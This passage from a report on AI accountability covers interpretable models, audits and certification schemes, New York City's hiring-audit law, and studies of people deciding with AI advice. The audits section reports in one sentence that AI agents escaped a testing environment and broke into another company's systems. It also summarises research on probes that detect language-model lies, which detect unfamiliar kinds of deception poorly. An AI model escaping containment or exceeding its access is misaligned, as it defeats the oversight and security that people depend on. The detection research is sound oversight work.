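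*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a system that makes predictions by averaging the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to similar ones. On 55 datasets, one version was 82.9% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the original black box, a loss the paper calls negligible. But that version spread its weight so widely that a lender with 10,000 past loans would have to look through the equivalent of about 2,900 to check one prediction. Limiting the system to the five most similar cases, few enough for a person to read, reduced accuracy to 81.3%. The measure of similarity remained opaque in every version.

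Neither system meets a strict definition of an interpretable model, because nobody can follow every step from input to output. They may still be worth using where the alternative is a complete black box, as long as nobody presents the weights or the similar cases as a full explanation.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument from noise does not extend to most images and text. If a photograph contains a chair, "chair" is the correct label every time, so there is little of the noise that makes many different models equally good. A pixel also means almost nothing on its own, so a points table has no meaningful inputs to add up. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate both fields.

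No interpretable model yet matches opaque models at recognising objects in photographs, summarising documents or answering questions in ordinary language. Image networks like the bird classifier that Rudin describes, and language models designed to be interpretable, are still worth pursuing. If a regulator allowed only interpretable models in breast screening, which Rudin's own rule would not require, clinics would have to stop using software like that in the Swedish trial, and screening would presumably find fewer cancers.

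Medical images can fall on either side of her division, depending on the question. Whether a mammogram shows a tumour now is close to a question with one right answer, but whether the woman will develop cancer in the next two years is noisy. A readable model might do well on the second question if it had useful facts, such as the woman's age and breast density.

One compromise is to use a black box to extract facts and a readable model to weigh them. For instance, a language model could record whether a patient's notes mention a fever, and a nurse could check that against the notes before a points score used it. People can check extracted facts much more easily than a risk score from the language model itself. But the readable model can only use the facts that the black box was told to extract, and any error in extraction carries over into the score.

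### A comparison for one particular decision

A hospital or lender cannot tell from benchmark averages how large the accuracy gap is for its own decision. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, moving on to additive models and only then trying more complex ones, measuring carefully at each stage. The organisation can then see how much accuracy it gains each time it gives up some readability.

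Models should be compared on the same cases and given the same facts. In the kidney study, logistic regression had only five facts about each donor while the tree-based models had the full record, so missing information may explain part of why it was less accurate. If reading a model exposes errors in the data, as it did with New York's electricity grid, developers should retrain the black box on the corrected data too. Otherwise they would credit the readable model with an improvement that both could share. Without a readable model, though, they might never have found the errors.

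The test also needs enough cases. When two models judge the same people, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If *d* is the share of such cases and *g* is the accuracy gap the tester wants to detect, then with the usual 5% significance and 80% power the number of cases needed is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*².

If the models differ in this way on 10% of cases, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 7,800 cases, and detecting a gap of two points takes about 2,000. A test on a few hundred heart patients could easily miss a real difference between models.

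The people responsible for the decision should set the largest acceptable loss before they see any results, as the Swedish researchers did for interval cancers. They should express it as misses and false alarms rather than a single accuracy figure. The test cases should come from the place where the model will be used.

Most importantly, the test has to measure the right outcome, which was impossible with the old records for pneumonia patients with asthma. For kidneys, a better test would include an additive model and an optimised tree, and would judge recommendations partly by how patients fared after their transplants. It would still leave out the discarded kidneys, because nobody knows how well they would have worked. To find out which system gets more good kidneys to patients, coordinators would have to try both, following one chosen at random for each donor.

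## Whether audits and marks tell good systems from bad ones

A hospital can compare two models itself, but a job applicant usually has to rely on someone else's findings. An audit report or certification mark helps the applicant only if good systems earn favourable reports or marks more often than bad systems do. That requires an assessor who sees enough of the system to find its faults and has a reason to report them, and someone who acts on the report. Most of the best-documented schemes have failed on at least one of these points, though a few have worked.

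### What an auditor needs to see

Companies often resist letting auditors look inside their models because they fear exposing trade secrets or personal data. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

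Goyal and colleagues tested how much such limits matter, and whether an auditor can make up for them with more data or computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied its size, how many of the model's answers it received and how far it could see into the model. At the shallowest level, the probe saw only the final answer. Deeper levels added the raw score behind the answer and then the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations.

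They repeated this for three kinds of audit (an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than a coin toss):

| Task | More data | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detecting that a developer has falsified a model's answers | Helps up to about 100 answers per model | Rarely helps | Raises the AUC by about 0.19 |
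| Detecting lies by a language model | Raises the AUC by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Raises the AUC by 0.035 at most | Raises the AUC by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one |

Looking inside the model hardly helped with the first task. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

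Companies can falsify the evidence they give to auditors, and access to the system mattered most for detecting this. A probe given only the final answers had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing.

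Lie detection fell in between. With access to one hidden layer and only 100 conversations, the probe had an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it had with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. But the value of access varied a lot between models. Using only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model, so a regulator who decided how much access auditors need by studying Gemma would give auditors of Mistral's model too little.

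These results suggest that regulators should match the access they require for auditors to the question the audit must answer. An auditor who compares selection rates needs complete records more than a view of the model's inner workings. Deeper access becomes much more valuable if the auditor has reason to doubt the records are genuine.

The numbers themselves will not apply to a hospital or an employer. For the first two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used more than 3,000 tiny models, each trained on artificial data with only five facts per case. They could train their probes on over a thousand similar models for which they knew the right answer, and a real auditor has no such collection. Their charts also show the best of 64 attempts at each combination, but an auditor would not know which attempt was best. However, a better method might find more with the same resources.

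The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average AUC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to chance, and more data often made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they trained on. An auditor with full access could therefore be excellent at catching known kinds of deception and still miss a new one.

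### Results that the audit itself creates

An auditor who sees everything can still get a false result from a mistake in the method. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe what went wrong when they audited five tests that developers use to check language models for problems such as bias and false statements. They planned to change the wording or layout of each question without changing its meaning, and see whether the model's score stayed the same. Then they would change the meaning and see whether the score changed. On a good test, the score should usually change only when the meaning does.

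On two of the tests, one of the layout changes never reached the models. One program made the change, but the program that prepared the questions for scoring ignored it. The models therefore received the same questions twice and got the same scores, which a reader would have taken as a sign that the tests were robust.

In another case, the software that read a model's answers recognised only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. Li and colleagues also introduced a new error while fixing an old one, and noticed it only because they looked at the raw outputs.

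One problem was in the grading method rather than the software. Li and colleagues gave a test a higher grade if changing the subject of a question changed the scores. But one of the five tests measures social bias, and a fair model should behave the same whichever group a question is about. A low grade on that test alone could not show whether the test was bad or the model was fair.

This was a single case with two small models and 200 questions per test, and Li and colleagues do not claim that other audits fail as often. But a second auditor who received only a published table of results could not have found any of these mistakes, which is a good reason to give reviewers the code and raw outputs as well.

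### Who pays the assessor

In most audit and certification schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Suppose an assessor earns €20,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. Failing the client would cost the assessor €100,000. If an undeserved pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, granting it is profitable on average unless discovery would cost the assessor more than €2 million. A good reputation might be worth that much, but only if customers notice when an assessor is lax.

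From the late 1990s, websites displayed seals from certifiers such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked the seals against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware.

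Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it did not arise just because simple sites have fewer ways to misbehave and less need for a seal. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, an earlier version of the work based on more than 500,000 popular sites, put the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe-certified sites at 5.4%.

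Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show when a seal should improve a sensible visitor's opinion of a site. The condition is

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site),

or in words, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 sites are trustworthy and 30 are not. If 10% of the trustworthy sites and 20% of the others get a seal, 97 good sites and 6 bad ones will display it. About 5.8% of the sites with a seal are then bad, compared with 2.7% of those without. A visitor would be safer avoiding the seal, even though 94% of the sites that have it are fine.

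TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet, and some only repeated what the law or credit-card companies already demanded. TRUSTe relied mostly on complaints from users and on what site owners said about their own sites. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to conclude that a site needed to change its practices. He also cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. If dishonest site owners can get a seal this easily, they may well want it more than honest owners who already have a good reputation.

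Edelman suggests that some people are slow to learn that a seal means little, which would explain why sites keep paying for it. A certifier that starts with reputable members can therefore use its reputation to sell seals for years after it begins admitting worse ones.

TRUSTe had some reasonable objections to Edelman's early findings. It replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly, and that one of the four sites he had named had never held a certificate and was on its customer list by mistake. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A site that kept every privacy promise but sent its members hundreds of emails a week could also meet TRUSTe's rules and fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. TRUSTe itself said in its defence that an accreditation programme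 like its own will tend to err towards rating companies as trustworthy.

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised to make on every company it certified. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews.

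Edelman found that the seal of a rival certifier, BBBOnline, had some positive value, though not much. The companies BBBOnline certified also paid for their certificates, but its requirements were somewhat stricter. Strict entry rules can apparently make up for part of the conflict of interest that payment creates.

### The breast implants with a CE mark

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants containing industrial silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times and announced each visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

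TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants or read PIP's business records, although the invoices might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made. Hundreds of thousands of women had the implants by the time French regulators found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland but also deceived it, and the rules did not oblige the assessor to look much harder. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, although it had to act on evidence that a product might not comply. An assessor who depends on a client's fees has little reason to do more than the rules require. EU law now requires notified bodies to inspect medical device makers without warning at least once every five years.

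### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Regulators could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. The best evidence for this comes from factories. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit law, cites research showing that third-party pollution auditors reported false data. In one of these studies, from 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. The auditors reported that about 7% of the factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the true share was about 59%.

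The researchers chose a group of factories at random, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

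The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors and how much from checking their work. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a hiring tool's fairness. But a regulator could send the same applicant records to a second auditor and compare the results, at least for a sample of audits. That would also catch some of the honest mistakes that Li and colleagues describe.

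Liability makes a careless assessor pay the people its mistake harmed. After the PIP breast implant scandal, Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a French appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. So the threat of liability may be real, but it is slow and hard to predict. Courts also need some idea of what a careful assessor would have done, and there is much less agreement about this for AI than for silicone implants. Very heavy liability might drive good auditors out of a field that already has too few.

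If the public paid for audits, auditors would no longer depend on the companies they examine. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and a government could cut the budget or lose interest. Public funding also does not guarantee careful audits. In New York, city officials, who were not paid by employers, missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found.

### New York City's audit law

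Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an employer use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It must also tell them how to request another selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

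The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial stake in the vendor or the employer. The employer still hires the auditor.

For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. That is well below the 0.8 in the US guideline on hiring rates, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the department's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published this result could keep using the tool without breaking the audit law, although an applicant might sue under anti-discrimination laws.

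When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities in the part of the ranking the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

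The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good employees. The New York Civil Liberties Union points out that these audits don't test whether tools work as their vendors advertise. A tool that chose applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios in a large enough audit. A useful tool could get a poor ratio if the groups differed in experience. The audits therefore give some information about unequal results, but they can't distinguish good hiring tools from bad ones overall.

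### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched for the documents the law requires. According to *Null Compliance*, they spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, looking through the company's website and its pages on job sites. The students and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

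The students found no report for about 95% of the employers, but a missing report does not prove a violation. Some employers had no jobs in New York at the time, and some may not have used hiring software. Others may have emailed the notice to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. Some reports may also have been on the employers' websites but too hard to find.

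The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore say the law does not apply, even if another employer needs an audit for the same software. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said they were not covered. Outsiders can't check this, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

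An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single one. A discrimination case can cost far more, and publishing a low ratio could give the plaintiff evidence. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One would expect this if employers mostly published good results, though the researchers say their data cannot prove that explanation.

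Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every published audit they could find, 116 in all, and reported that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the Cornell result, which concerns the share of individual ratios that are low rather than the share of audits with at least one. A full audit contains 23 ratios, three of which are always 1 because they belong to the most-selected groups. If each of the other 20 had the same small chance of being low as in the Cornell sample, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. An applicant can therefore conclude little from a single low ratio in a long report, especially if the group is small.

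A high ratio is not very reassuring either, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left out people for whom this information was missing. In another of the department's invented examples, the software advances 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones, a ratio of 0.84. But the calculation leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the software rejected them all and 1.27 if it advanced them all.

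Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

The rules allow auditors to use test data when there are too few real records. One audit used a random-number function to generate the scores of imaginary applicants. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit could show anything about how the tool treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

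Goyal and colleagues' first task was very close to what New York asks of its auditors, and data mattered far more for that task than access to the model. The auditors' main weakness was therefore probably that the race or sex of so many applicants was unknown, rather than that vendors kept their models secret.

### What the city did with the reports

Local Law 144 relies on public pressure and complaints. An applicant is supposed to read the audit and perhaps apply elsewhere, or tell the city if something is wrong. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached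 the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller whom the hotline told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The city had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employers had published what they should. The city had a workbook for such reviews and a technology office that could have helped, but it used neither.

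No court has confirmed the 17 potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The city's review could not have found employers that committed the more serious violation of using a covered tool and publishing nothing.

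The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a department that receives few complaints and rarely investigates without one would see little evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer review of audits and more use of technical experts, and said it would monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year.

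The city refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to follow up fully on the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

Better complaint handling will help only if applicants know what to complain about. An applicant who sees no notice cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or doesn't use such a tool. In an article by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann called the law "absolutely toothless" and blamed the freedom it gives employers.

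Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all on one website. Employers could then not replace or withdraw an unfavorable report unnoticed. At least one employer in New York took down a report with two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool. The website would still not show which employers were required to file an audit. The city could address that by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Filing neither would be a violation that anyone could see, and a signed statement would give investigators a specific claim to check.

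The city has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026). According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and require them to give notice when they use it. An Illinois employer can therefore breach the state's law on AI in hiring solely because its tool produces discriminatory results, whereas New York's audit law penalises an employer only for failing to commission the audit, publish it or tell applicants about the tool.

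## Whether people, AI or both together decide better

In experiments, people with AI advice have on average decided better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. New York's audits examine hiring software on its own, but a recruiter often reads the scores and then decides, so the result also depends on the recruiter. Supporters of the other approaches make assumptions about people that don't hold in general. Those who want to ban AI from a decision assume that humans make it well enough alone, those who want explanations assume that reviewers will use them to catch errors, and those who approve a system because it did well in tests assume that staff will use its advice sensibly.

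### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm trained on past bail cases in New York City. State law let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so the algorithm predicted that risk. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

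Records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. Jailing the 10 of those 90 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest would also leave 80 released. The records show whether those 10 missed court, because the lenient judges had released them. If 6 did, only 9 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 12 of the 80 released by the strict judges.

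This method can only add people to those the judges jailed. To estimate the effect of also releasing people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed at first that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut what they call crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

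The assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is if judges jail people for good reasons that the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. Judges may also have aims besides getting defendants back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these and found that violent crime would fall too, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

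A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That estimate is consistent with most of them making no such mistakes.

### A judge with and without the score

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm deciding alone, which is not how courts use one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people without a deposit or require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, the score that Wang and colleagues criticised for leading some courts to detain too many people. The score is based on age and nine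 facts about criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation.

The lottery makes it possible to count changes in the judge's errors without knowing what everyone would have done. The figures in this table are invented:

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without a deposit, then rearrested | 140 | 150 |
| Released without a deposit, not rearrested | 560 | 570 |
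| Required to pay cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because scores were assigned to cases at random, about the same number of people in each group would have been rearrested if the judge had released them all. With the score, the judge releases 10 more people who are rearrested, which adds 10 misses. The judge also releases 10 more people who stay out of trouble, so there must be 10 fewer false alarms among those who had to pay. The total number of errors is unknown, but it is the same with or without the score.

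Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the real trial either. Without seeing the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but left the error rate unchanged. The trial did not test the score deciding alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. They concluded that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have led to worse decisions.

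This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York results. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on the city's cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a short score built from cases across the country. The Wisconsin results also come from interim data on one county. If the judge there made better decisions than the tool, mostly ignoring it was right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and would have done better to follow it more often. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would lose the good judgement of that minority, but a court would also lose useful help with the other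 judges' cases if it banned the algorithm.

A recommendation can also influence a judge without giving the judge new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks that recommendations change the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

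### Diagnosis on paper

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a much larger gap in favour of AI. The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

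The first comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. Medical journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally call in a specialist, but Microsoft tested doctors individually and did not include specialist teams. The emergency cases are a fairer test, and the gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than the two-point loss from a ban in the earlier example.

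But all the patients were simulated from cases in which someone had already examined the real patient and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The study also measured diagnoses, not recovery. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

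An earlier study came a little closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model the records of patients the emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, had led to heart inflammation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praised the paper but objected to a press release saying that AI had beaten doctors at emergency decisions. The model had given a second opinion from records, not managed a patient in real time.

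A model can also be accurate on final diagnoses but weak at an earlier stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a test of 21 general-purpose models with 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider. A doctor needs that list most at the start, when leaving out a dangerous possibility may mean not ordering the test that would reveal it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better.

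### Why two heads are not always better

A doctor using a good AI system can perform worse than the system alone. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

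This result fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

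*g* = (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

| What people with AI were compared with | *g* | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, counting only choices between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
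| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first row means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. Advice therefore helped, and a rule that lets AI advise but not decide should keep some of that benefit. But where the AI was better alone, some of its advantage was lost when people made the final decision.

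Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one study that they discuss, the same kinds of participant worked with equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

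For a decision with two possible answers, a little arithmetic shows when the final say is worth having. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *v* the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right, then

final accuracy = *a* + *v*(2*q* − 1).

Overriding an AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, which limits how often a reviewer can usefully do it. An AI that is right 86% of the time makes 14 errors in 100 cases. A reviewer who catches all 14 but overrides more than 28 cases will still be less accurate than the AI alone, because every override beyond those 14 is a mistake.

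Most of these experiments predate today's best models, and many used students or people recruited online. Results varied greatly. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the figures are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. If newer AI outperforms people at more tasks, the last row of the first table will presumably describe more decisions.

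### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether a hotel review was deceptive, saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned more for each correct answer. People who saw the AI's advice were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who didn't. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

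Reluctance to switch to the AI's answer cannot fully explain the result. If people start at 55.5% accuracy and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will disagree with it in about 46% of cases, and the AI will be right in most of those. Switching to the AI's answer in a random 28% of the disagreements would still raise their accuracy to about 64%. So the participants probably switched at the wrong times, were less accurate to begin with than the comparison group, or saw reviews on which the AI was less accurate than usual. A buyer who knew only that the AI was 86% accurate would have badly misjudged its value.

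Telling people how accurate an AI is does not help them much. Buijsman reports a study by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the model's actual performance made more difference. Agreement settled at about 75% after participants saw that the model had been right 55% of the time, and rose to between 85% and 90% after they saw that it had always been right. This is a problem for the AI Act, which requires the maker of a hiring tool to state its accuracy in the instructions. Recruiters may rely on a weak tool almost as much as a strong one unless they learn how its past recommendations turned out, and they never learn this for rejected applicants.

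People can also trust AI too much. Klingbeil and colleagues found that participants in a game with financial risks followed advice that contradicted their own judgement and the information in front of them, just because they knew it came from an AI. This sometimes hurt other players as well.

Crowdworkers judging hotel reviews may be careless in ways that professionals are not, so Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters is more relevant to high-stakes decisions. According to Buijsman, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose tool was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose tool was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped looking carefully at the candidates.

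More experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, so they did better than others with the weaker tool but worse than others with the stronger one. An employer that switches to the more accurate tool can't assume that its hiring will improve, even if an auditor has confirmed both accuracy figures.

### When explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that explained the AI's advice to people and those that did not. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI should divide the work.

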